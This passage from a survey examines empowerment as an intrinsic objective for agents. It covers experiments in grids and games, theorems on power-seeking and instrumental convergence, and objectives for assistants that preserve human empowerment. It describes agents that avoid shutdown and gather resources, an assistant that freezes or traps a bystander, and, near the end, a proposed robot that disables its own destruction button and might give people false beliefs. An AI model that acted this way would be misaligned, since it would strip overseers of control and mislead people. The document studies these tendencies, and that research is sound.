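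The theorem needs only discrete time and finite sets of actions and observations, but it is narrower than the example suggests. In a deterministic environment, plasticity in this sense is always zero, because the agent's past actions determine everything it observes. Most of the grid agents therefore had no plasticity to trade for empowerment. The limit applies to plasticity and empowerment over the same stretch of time, so an agent can alternate between learning and controlling. Abel and colleagues have not yet measured either quantity in trained agents.

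The theorem also limits only the control that an agent exercises, not control it has but doesn't use. In the corridor, the hidden coin sets the lamp in every room whenever the mouse leaves the lever alone, so a mouse in the last room can still track the coin by watching the lamp. It loses track of the coin only while it keeps pulling the lever. An agent that seeks potential empowerment would go to the same room, but that objective doesn't require it to pull the lever.

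## Comparisons with other intrinsic objectives and with people

An agent with some other objective might also keep a pole upright, avoid lava or stay near food. To find out which behaviours are specific to empowerment, researchers have to compare it with other objectives in the same world, using agents with the same body and the same knowledge of the rules. Few have done so, and some of those who did used only a rough approximation of empowerment.

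### Variety instead of control

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, compared empowerment with an objective of their own, the *maximum occupancy principle*. An agent that follows it tries to take as many different paths through its world as it can. It maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ [α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ)]

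The first term, weighted by α, is the entropy of the agent's choice of action, and the second, weighted by β, is the entropy of what happens next. In a deterministic world the second term is zero, so only the entropy of the agent's actions counts. The best policy then takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(γV(s′)/α), where V(s′) is the value of the state the action leads to. If all the next states are equally good, the agent acts at random. If only one action avoids starvation, the agent takes it almost every time.

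Empowerment depends on how many distinguishable results an agent can produce, whereas occupancy rewards variety in the actions themselves. An agent with nine buttons that do nothing has zero empowerment, but by pressing them at random it gains log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, of action entropy at every step. In a room where every move ends in a random neighbouring cell, one-step empowerment is also zero, but an occupancy agent with a positive β gains from the randomness. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found that such an agent could be drawn to a noisy room, although it spent less time there if it looked far enough ahead to take the need for food into account.

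The main comparison took place in four rooms of 5 by 5 cells, joined by one-cell doorways, with food in one corner of each room. The agents could move in eight directions or stand still. Every step used one unit of energy, and an agent with no energy left could never move again. All the agents had access to the exact rules of this environment. The empowerment agent computed empowerment with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm over all 59,049 five-action sequences and followed the greedy rule. It was compared with an agent rewarded for staying alive, with a tiny bonus for food, and an agent based on the *free energy principle*, a theory in which agents act to make a preferred set of states likely.

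| | Four rooms with food | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|
| Occupancy | Moved through all four rooms | Kept swinging the pole from side to side |
| Empowerment | Alternated between the middle of a room and its food | Kept the pole near upright |
| Free energy | Kept to a small part of the rooms | Avoided large angles |
| Reward for survival | Spent most of its time near one food source | Kept the pole near upright |

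In episodes of 50,000 steps, the occupancy agent visited every cell unless the food supplied very little energy. The researchers made the survival agent act at random 45 per cent of the time so that it would live as long as the occupancy agent, but it covered less ground. An agent that always moved at random starved before it had visited many cells. The evidence for the empowerment agent is a map of the cells it visited and a video. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say it went back and forth "ad nauseam", so it evidently fed itself.

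The comparison favours the occupancy agent in one respect, because that agent maximises variety of behaviour. It also planned about a hundred steps ahead, while the empowerment agent looked only five steps beyond its next move. A longer horizon or better planning might have changed where the empowerment agent settled, but it would probably still have settled, since a state's potential empowerment doesn't fall with repeated visits. Skill-learning agents, by contrast, vary their behaviour.

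The agent's choice of the middle of a room is harder to explain. With plenty of energy, an agent in a doorway can reach every cell of both adjoining rooms in five steps, at least 51 cells in total. From the middle of a room it can reach at most 47. If only positions counted, a greedy agent would walk to a doorway. But the agent's state also includes its energy. Near food, it can end up in the same cell with different amounts of energy, and these extra outcomes may have kept it in one room.

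On the cart and pole, the empowerment agent moved similarly to the survival agent. In this simulation, the episode effectively ends once the pole leans more than 36 degrees or the cart reaches the end of its track. A simple reward for staying alive is therefore enough to produce balancing, though it would not be enough for the freely swinging pendulum.

### Curiosity on ice

In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) compared empowerment with two forms of curiosity. Their grid contained walls, lava that ended the episode, and ice where the agent slipped at random. The agent started in a corner and had to pass through a gap between walls and lava to reach the rest of the grid. One curious agent sought novelty. The other sought *information gain*, which is how much it expected an observation to change its model of the world. All the agents learned their models by counting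 what happened after each action.

Over 10,000 steps and five runs, the information-gain agent discovered the most states, but it often died. It kept returning to the ice to try to learn to predict its random movements there, and slid into the lava. The empowerment agent never died because it stayed where it had started. An agent that added the two rewards explored most of the grid, avoided the ice once it had learned that it couldn't control its movements there, and discovered more states per death than agents using either reward alone.

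The empowerment agent failed to explore for two reasons, one general and one specific to this experiment. The general reason is that the agent starts with a model in which an untried action could lead anywhere, so an unvisited cell appears to offer no control. The same problem kept an agent with an incomplete model from finding the second of the two small rooms. The specific reason is that empowerment was the same everywhere on ordinary floor, at log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The agent could turn left, turn right or step forward, its state included the direction it was facing, and its horizon was a single step. The three actions therefore had three different results, even in front of a wall, where stepping forward changes nothing but turning still does. Even an agent with a perfect model would have no reason to walk anywhere except off the ice.

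Mantiuk and colleagues repeated the test with Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of the world from images. The empowerment version now explored the whole corner where it started but still didn't get through the gap. Its reward was also further from the original definition of empowerment. Finding the best distribution of actions required too much computation, so the researchers assumed that the agent chooses all actions with equal probability. Even with a perfect learned model, the resulting reward is only a lower limit on one-step empowerment.

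### An approximate reward for rare successes

If a task gives a reward only at the very end, an agent may never find it by chance. Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, tested whether an intrinsic bonus would help. All their agents received the task reward. A "curious" agent also received a bonus for observations that a neural network found hard to compress and reconstruct, which tend to be unfamiliar ones. An "empowerment-inspired" agent received a bonus based on two networks that predict the next observation:

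bonus = (error without knowing the action) − (error when the action is known)

The bonus is large when knowing the action greatly improves the prediction, as one would expect where the agent's actions matter. But it covers only one step and only the actions the agent takes, so it is closer to effective empowerment than to the channel capacity.

Massari and colleagues argue that, under three assumptions, maximising this bonus also maximises a lower limit on empowerment. Their derivation is flawed because it treats the networks' loss, which training minimises, as an estimate of an information measure that training is supposed to increase. With the sign corrected, the same steps would lead to the opposite conclusion. The intuition about the two prediction errors therefore justifies the bonus better than the proof does.

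The agents trained on three tasks: reaching a goal in the third of three rooms, fetching a key to open a door with a goal behind it, and fetching a key from one end of a corridor to reach a ball at the other. The table gives the average number of steps, over ten runs, before an agent succeeded consistently. If the agent never did, the run counted as 10 million steps.

| | No bonus | Curious | Empowerment-inspired |
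|---|---|---|---|
| Three rooms | 6,700,000 | 330,000 | 670,000 |
| Door and key | 2,800,000 | 1,200,000 | 2,700,000 |
| Key in a corridor | 250,000 | 280,000 | 210,000 |

Both bonuses made a large difference in the three rooms, where the curious agent was twice as fast as the empowerment-inspired one. In the second task, the differences were statistically significant only when the researchers left out one unusual run, and the curious agent then came out ahead. The empowerment-inspired agent was fastest in the corridor, but its advantage over the agent without a bonus is doubtful because Massari and colleagues used one-sided tests and chose their direction after looking at the learning curves. Their p-value of 0.041 would be about 0.08 in a two-sided test.

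Massari and colleagues conclude that empowerment may drive exploration about as well as curiosity does. This is compatible with Mantiuk's agent staying in its corner, because the two agents were rewarded for different things. Massari's agent had a task to complete and was rewarded for actions it had just taken, while Mantiuk's had no task and was rewarded for being in a state with high one-step capacity. A bonus like Massari's can help an agent find a distant goal even if seeking potential empowerment would have kept it in one place.

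Kobayashi (2026), in *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling*, uses approximate empowerment to choose among actions. The agent's policy, trained on a task, proposes several actions, and the agent picks one at random, favoring those with higher estimated empowerment. The designer can change the strength of this preference immediately, whereas changing a reward bonus affects behavior only after further learning. Kobayashi reports better performance on simulated walking tasks. These tasks already reward movement, so the result is about empowerment as an aid to learning, as it was for the ant and humanoid that combined empowerment with a task reward.

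### A head start on later tasks

According to the usefulness hypothesis, an agent should benefit from seeking empowerment before it knows its task. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*. They trained a policy network to seek empowerment in a grid, then trained the same network to reach a goal, changing only the reward.

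To avoid having to choose a single horizon, they added up the empowerment for all of them:

E_λ(s) = E₁(s) + λE₂(s) + λ²E₃(s) + …

where Eₙ is n-step empowerment and λ, between 0 and 1, gives longer horizons less weight. This avoids "boredom" at long horizons, because the shorter ones continue to count. In the empty 5 by 5 room with λ = 0.9, the sum for the centre is always at least 3.5 bits higher than the sum for a corner once the horizons extend to eight steps or more.

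Schneider and colleagues tested five reinforcement-learning algorithms, two of which received images of the grid. They report that pre-training made later learning more efficient, and that policies pre-trained with long horizons were effective starting points. A plausible reason is that a pre-trained policy has already learned to leave corners and dead ends and head for places close to many possible goals.

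This advantage differs from the one in the adaptation theorem, which assumes that the agent is already in the empowered state when it learns the reward. Here the agent starts again from the beginning and keeps only its habits, some of which may be wrong for the new task. If the goal is in the corner where the agent starts, a habit of walking to the centre hinders it.

The researchers calculated empowerment from the complete rules of the grid. Anyone who has those rules can also compute the shortest route to any goal without pre-training or trial and error. The experiment therefore tests the principle under ideal conditions. The principle's practical value depends on whether the benefit remains when the agent has to estimate empowerment, and when its experience during pre-training counts towards the total experience it needs.

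### Measuring language-model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, use empowerment to score agents rather than to drive them. A language-model agent is a program in which a text-generating model repeatedly reads a description of its situation, chooses an action and reads the result. The agents received ordinary instructions to reach a goal, and the researchers measured afterwards how much their actions had influenced what came later.

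The measure was effective empowerment, here the information that a single action carries about the state a random number of steps later, averaged over the states the agent visits.

Counting states doesn't work well with text, because different wordings, such as "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2", can describe the same situation. Song and colleagues' method, EELMA, therefore turns each text into a short list of numbers, so that different descriptions of one situation can have similar lists. It then trains two scoring networks to pick out what actually happened later from alternatives taken from other episodes. One network receives the current observation and the action, and the other receives only the observation. EELMA estimates the action's influence as the average difference between the two networks' scores for what actually happened later. Song and colleagues acknowledge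 that the estimate can still be biased if there are few alternatives or the training is imperfect.

The researchers checked their estimates of empowerment in two text-based games where they could also calculate the values directly. Of the two 2024 models they tested, GPT-4o-mini played on a 5 by 5 grid with boxes, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the Tower of Hanoi with four disks. Across 800 recorded episodes, the estimated and calculated values ranked states similarly, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. Empowerment was lowest when immovable boxes enclosed the agent, higher when there was an open route, and higher still when the agent could push the boxes. When the researchers added boxes or disks, effective empowerment fell as a share of the theoretical maximum, and the agents' average reward also fell. They also report a strong correlation between empowerment and performance on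 web browsing and on tasks with software tools.

Part of this correlation comes from the way the test works. An agent that always takes the same action in a given situation scores zero, however good the action is. The agents in the games scored above zero partly because the researchers gave them random goals. Suppose an agent at a crossroads has to go north, south, east or west, depending on the goal. If it is competent, its first step reliably predicts where it will be several steps later, so it can score up to 2 bits, but if it wanders, its later steps soon make the first a poor predictor. Reaching varied goals therefore tends to produce a high score, whether or not the agent tends to seek control.

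The score is still useful. It needs no list of correct answers, and Song and colleagues found that actions with high scores often marked turning points in an episode. But comparing two agents is fair only if they faced a similar variety of goals.

### People who seem to seek options

The evidence that people are drawn to empowerment comes mostly from games. Brändle and colleagues (2023) studied an alchemy game in which players combine elements to make new ones. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) write in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* that adults in that study tried to maximise empowerment by creating elements that increased the number of reactions available to them. They also cite a study by Melnikoff and colleagues that linked empowerment to "flow", the feeling of effortless mastery, and one by Yiu and colleagues in which children and adults used empowerment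 as a cue for working out what causes what.

An alchemy game suits the question because elements differ in how many others they react with. But a curious player also has reason to make versatile elements, since each untried reaction may produce something new. The two motives can favour different elements once the player knows some of the results. Suppose one element takes part in ten reactions whose products the player has already seen, and another takes part in two unknown ones. If all the products are different, a player who maximises options prefers the first element, and a curious player prefers the second. For telling the motives apart, how often players face such choices matters more than how many people take part.

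### Children, adults and agents in the same game

Lidayan and colleagues studied adults and children aged 8 to 12 in Crafter, the survival game that Ji and colleagues later used. None of the participants had played it before. They played for up to 20 minutes, with no goal and no visible score. Children took more than 1,300 actions on average and adults more than 2,700. Each group had about two dozen people, judging by the reported correlations and p-values.

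The artificial agents learned from scratch over a million steps, with 13 training runs for each objective. One was rewarded for entropy, one for a form of information gain and one for the game's achievements. A fourth acted at random. Adults explored further than both agents with intrinsic rewards on every measure. Children did about as well as the information-gain agent, except that they covered more of the map. The study didn't train an agent to seek empowerment, so it doesn't show how such an agent would compare with a person.

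Instead, the researchers calculated three quantities from each player's record and compared them with how many achievements the player had unlocked.

| | What raises it | Linked to achievements in adults | Linked to achievements in children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Visiting many different states, and visiting them evenly | Yes | Yes |
| Information gain | Trying actions the player has seldom tried in that state | Yes | Not significantly |
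| Empowerment | Reaching states where the player's actions have distinct, predictable results | Yes | Yes |

Lidayan and colleagues suggest that children may try more actions that have no effect, which would raise their information gain without unlocking anything. They take the positive results as a sign that all three objectives may help motivate exploration, and write that human performance "appeared to be driven by empowerment" as well as by the other two.

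The correlation is weak evidence for this because each player's empowerment score depended on how many states the player had found. The score was the sum of the one-step empowerment of every state, calculated from the player's own experience. A player who has found ten states with three distinct results in each scores roughly 16 bits, and one who has found twenty such states scores roughly 32, although no single state gave the second player more control. The description of a state also included the player's inventory, so collecting a new material creates a new state, which can add to the total, and it is also an achievement. Some correlation between total empowerment and achievements was therefore to be expected whatever the players wanted.

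The artificial agents in the same study show that an agent's score is not reliable evidence of its objective. The information-gain agents reached higher empowerment than the children did, although nobody had trained them to seek it. The entropy agents had lower entropy than the other trained agents, although entropy was their reward. Inferring an objective from a record of human play is even less certain, because researchers don't know the players' objectives.

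To test whether people maximise empowerment, researchers would need to predict individual choices in situations where the objectives lead to different actions. A person who cared only about potential empowerment would stop exploring after finding a good enough place, as Mantiuk's agent did, but few people play games that way. People also bring outside knowledge to a game, such as that a pickaxe is for mining, which could lead them to useful states even if they had no preference for keeping options open.

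Lidayan and colleagues found another candidate, setting goals, by recording what the players said aloud to themselves. Children who spent a larger share of this talk naming goals explored more successfully, but this was not true of adults. A child who decides to make a pickaxe and then makes one also visits new states, tries new actions and gains new options, so all three measures can rise even if the child is pursuing none of them.

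## Survival, resources and other agents

An agent that seeks empowerment has a reason to stay alive even if nobody rewards it for surviving. In many simulations a dead agent can no longer affect anything, so its empowerment is zero bits, which is why the block-building agent avoided lava. A living agent permanently shut in a single cell, with a sensor that reports only its position, also has zero empowerment, the same as a dead one.

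This self-protection has limits. A greedy agent compares expected values, so it would leave a safe place worth 3 bits for a gamble with a 10% chance of death and a 90% chance of reaching a place worth 4 bits, because the gamble averages 3.6 bits. An agent in the corner of the 5 by 5 room would also gain empowerment by dying if the simulation returned dead agents to the centre.

The same formula leads an agent to gather a resource whenever the resource lets it reach more outcomes. Suppose an agent on an open grid looks five steps ahead, senses only its position, and burns one unit of fuel per move.

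| Units of fuel | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells within reach | 1 | 5 | 13 | 25 | 41 | 61 | 61 |
| Empowerment in bits | 0 | 2.32 | 3.70 | 4.64 | 5.36 | 5.93 | 5.93 |

The first unit is worth 2.32 bits, the fifth 0.57 and the sixth nothing, because the agent can't use a sixth within its horizon. An agent that adds up empowerment over time would still benefit from the sixth unit, because it would run short later. Wood had a similar value for the agent in Crafter, which needed it to make tools.

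### The same things as means

According to the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated in 2012, many intelligent agents with different final goals are likely to seek survival and resources, because these would help with so many goals in so many situations. For example, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that turns the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics.

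The two kinds of agent differ in how they use the means they acquire. A robot that has to deliver a parcel will use its last fuel to arrive, and if its reward were highest when it was switched off, it would switch itself off. An agent that seeks potential empowerment has no reason to do either, since both would leave it unable to act.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of the thesis for agents that always choose the best policy for their reward. They define the power of a state s as

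POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions of [V(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

In their example world, an agent can go into a left-hand room, go into a right-hand room or shut down permanently. The agent can settle in one state in the left-hand room and in either of two states in the right-hand room. If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, POWER after shutdown is 1/2, because the agent has to take whatever reward it finds there. In either of the two right-hand states, POWER is 2/3, because the agent can settle in whichever state has the higher reward. A shut-down agent therefore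 has three-quarters of the POWER it would have in the right-hand states, but its empowerment is zero bits, compared with 1 bit in those states.

Turner and colleagues also point out that empowerment can miss choices made along the way because it depends only on the final observation. Suppose there are two buildings, and in each an agent passes through one of two rooms and ends in one of two others. In the first building, the agent's first choice determines where it ends. In the second, it can make both choices freely. Two-step empowerment is 1 bit in both, but POWER is higher in the second because the agent can collect the better reward at each stage.

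### Counting shuffled rewards

The theorem concerns what happens when one takes any reward function and shuffles which state gets which reward. Suppose the futures available after action a include a copy of those available after action a′, in the sense that swapping some pairs of states turns the second set into part of the first. Suppose also that the agent can't get to the states behind either action by some other route. Then

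number of shuffles that favour a ≥ number of shuffles that favour a′

In the example world, going right is therefore optimal for at least as many shuffles as going left. The proof pairs each reward function that favours left with one that favours right by swapping the rewards of matching states.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few worlds have such neat symmetries, and that irregular randomness can break the symmetry. They also prove that for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited time, only where they can end up matters, not how they get there. Shutdown is usually a single final state, while a working agent has many possible destinations, so most shuffles favour avoiding shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, walking into a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of other endings possible.

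Turner and Tadepalli's follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raises the guaranteed share in the example world from half to three-quarters. The agent can stay permanently in four states, one of which is shutdown. If the four rewards differ, a random shuffle assigns the highest one to shutdown a quarter of the time.

An action that leads to more POWER isn't always optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example where one road leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The second road is still optimal for two-thirds of random rewards, because the first is usually a detour. The proofs also assume an agent that acts optimally in a finite world it observes completely. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies.

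Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but none of these theorems proves it. They say they don't yet understand when seeking POWER takes control away from others.

### What a count can predict

The main objection is that designers don't pick reward functions by shuffling. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values of the two options gives a person who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that the first person could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates more shuffles that favour crime without making crime more likely. Turner and colleagues had already noted that some shuffles may be likelier than others and that designers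 usually try to specify a good reward. But they also think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

The theorem is still mathematically valid despite this objection, but the model leaves out how training selects an agent's goals. Forecasts about a trained agent therefore also need evidence about that process.

Thorstad adds a thought experiment that replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move among freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, most shuffles favour entering it, so designers could apparently make agents harmless by offering it to them. If a sensible agent would instead treat all of Dreamland as a single dull state, then the number of states is also a poor guide to how the agent would treat shutdown.

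That reply doesn't work for an empowerment-driven agent, because such an agent maximises the number of distinguishable states it can reach. If it could reach 1,000 Dreamland states at every step, and its sensor could tell them apart, its empowerment there would be 9.97 bits, compared with 5.93 bits for five steps on an open grid, so it would enter Dreamland and stay.

Thorstad also distinguishes between something being useful for many goals, many agents pursuing it, and agents pursuing it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Money is useful to almost everyone, but most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things.

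The experiments in grids and in Crafter give concrete examples of how a key, a tool or an open route can be useful to an agent by letting it bring about more outcomes. They can't show that agents with other goals would seek the same things, because control was already these agents' goal. They also can't show how far such an agent would go at other people's expense, because most of these worlds contained nobody else, or only enemies.

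### A companion that counts the player's options

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, put a second party into the objective. They wanted a computer-controlled companion for a human player that would be helpful in any game, without a script. For each possible action a, the companion computes

score(a) = α_P E_P + α_T E_T + α_C E_C

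and takes the action with the highest score. E_P is the player's expected empowerment after the action, and E_C is the companion's own. E_T, which they call *transfer empowerment*, is the channel capacity from the companion's actions to what the player later senses. It is high when the companion is in a position to affect the player.

The researchers tried this in a small dungeon game where the player, the companion and the enemies take turns to move, shoot or wait. The companion knew the rules and looked two of its own turns ahead. They found the weights by trial and error.

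| Term | Weight | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Player's empowerment | 0.5 | The companion doesn't defend the player |
| Transfer empowerment | 0.3 | The companion keeps its distance from the player |
| Companion's own empowerment | 0.2 | The companion still shoots an enemy that threatens the player |

When an enemy was about to kill the player, the companion shot the enemy as long as the player's empowerment was given any weight, whatever the other two weights were. Guckelsberger and colleagues explain that without this term the companion has no access to what the player senses. That explanation is incomplete, because transfer empowerment also uses the player's sensor and should also fall to zero if the player dies.

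A companion that maximized only its own empowerment would have stayed in the middle of a room, since a corridor leaves it few places to go. With a transfer weight of at least 0.3, it followed the player through the corridor. In open space, the player's empowerment term kept it out of the player's way and the transfer term kept it close, so it settled diagonally from the player, where it could help without blocking a move.

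The researchers had to repair the formula by adding two assumptions about people and games that the original objective lacked. At first the companion ignored injuries that would not kill the player within its short horizon, because in this game a wounded character can do as much as a healthy one. The researchers changed the companion's predictions so that a character at half health succeeds with only half its actions. Each injury then lowers empowerment, and the companion steps in earlier. The companion also tended to flee from the player, because it predicted that the player was as likely to shoot it as to do anything else. The researchers therefore excluded any player action likely to reduce the companion's empowerment to zero from its predictions.

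When enemies threatened both characters, the companion first saved itself and let the player take a hit, then killed the player's attacker. If the next hit would have killed the player, the weights led the companion to sacrifice itself instead.

The evidence is maps and videos of a few staged scenes. There are no success rates, and no study of how people liked playing with the companion. The researchers left two tests for later. One was a game with shared supplies, such as ammunition, where the companion's options would compete with the player's, and the other was reversing the principle to create enemies. Turner and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Guckelsberger, Salge and Julian Togelius as showing that an agent that minimises a human player's empowerment behaves like an adversary.

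### Helping one person at another's expense

The companion had only one person to help, but *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* adds a bystander whose control isn't part of the assistant's objective. A user and a bystander walk around a 5 by 5 grid, each heading for a goal that reappears elsewhere once they reach it. An assistant can move the boxes that block their way. Researchers trained the assistant either to maximise the user's effective empowerment over three steps or to help the user reach the current goal. The table gives the share of 100 generated layouts in which the bystander's empowerment was lower with the trained assistant than with one that acts at random.

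| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives gave significantly different results only for the two more capable assistants. The paper suggests that the goal-driven assistant froze the bystander to stop it interfering with the user. The empowerment-driven assistant had less reason to do this, because it estimated the user's empowerment by assuming that the bystander moves at random.

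Other harms occurred without any such intervention. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another built a narrow gap out of boxes and stood in it. A third left the bystander boxed into a corner because freeing the bystander would not have helped the user.

Under the paper's definition, any decrease in the bystander's empowerment counts as disempowerment. If the table applies that definition without a threshold, an assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander would still score about 50 per cent, so most of these rates are hard to distinguish from chance. The 96 per cent rate is well above chance, and the 27 and 31 per cent rates suggest that the bystander more often kept or gained control. In the last row, the random assistant used for comparison also freezes the bystander now and then,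 which makes a trained assistant look better than it would in comparison with one that does nothing.

The estimate is crude because it varies only a person's first action and then has everyone, including the assistant, move at random. It therefore measures how much room the current layout leaves, not how the trained assistant will respond. The layouts are also unusual, because the program that generates them starts the user in a spot that boxes can close off. In a separate set of 110 layouts with keys, an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 106. These results suggest that disempowerment depends at least as much on the layout as on the assistant's objective, which the paper stresses.

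A theorem in the paper shows that the bystander loses control overall if the assistant chooses actions that help the user and hurt the bystander often enough for the bystander's losses to exceed any gains elsewhere. This is almost true by definition, and it doesn't predict which environments will meet the condition.

One remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 layouts, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals, so someone has to decide how much of the user's success to give up for the bystander's control.

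### Machines that maximise people's options

In 2017, Salge and Polani proposed empowerment as a replacement for Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics. A robot would look after people by keeping their empowerment high. This is appealing because the robot needn't know what anyone wants. If it clears a blocked door, for example, people can use the door for any purpose. Harming someone would usually lower their empowerment by leaving them with fewer options.

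But a person may want something other than more control. A robot that maximised a traveller's reachable places would take them to a crossroads when they wanted to go home. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, raise a related problem, which is that channel capacity takes no account of human error. They replace it with a measure based on the chance C(g) that a person will attain each possible goal g:

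I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The sum runs over all the goals the person might have, and the exponent ζ (suggested value 2) gives more weight to goals the person can attain reliably. Someone who can attain any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits, as with empowerment in a deterministic world.

The two measures differ when people make mistakes. A robot that maximises channel capacity offers as long a menu as it can. Heitzig and Potham show that, if people choose less accurately as the menu grows, their own robot stops at about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) items, where β measures how accurately the person chooses. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, it stops at 19 items. Many people would still find that menu too long, because the person picks the intended item only 53 per cent of the time.

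Their robot also asks for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong order one time in ten and each step of delay discounts the result by 1 per cent, asking once raises the discounted chance of the right result from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time then lowers it slightly. A robot that maximised channel capacity would obey at once, without asking.

To decide whose options count, Heitzig and Potham combine the individual values into

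P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over people and ξ sets how strongly the measure protects those with least power. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each give P = 1, while one person with 4 bits and another with none give −0.09, although the total number of bits is the same. A robot following this measure would have a reason to free the bystander in the corner, but only if its designers had included the bystander in the sum.

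Heitzig and Potham derive these behaviours in toy models and leave realistic tests for later. Some of their predictions are less welcome. The robot might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them attain more goals. In most versions of their two-button example, the robot lets a person pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because losing the robot permanently would leave the person with fewer options. The robot protects itself as a means to human empowerment, and nothing in its objective refers to its own survival.
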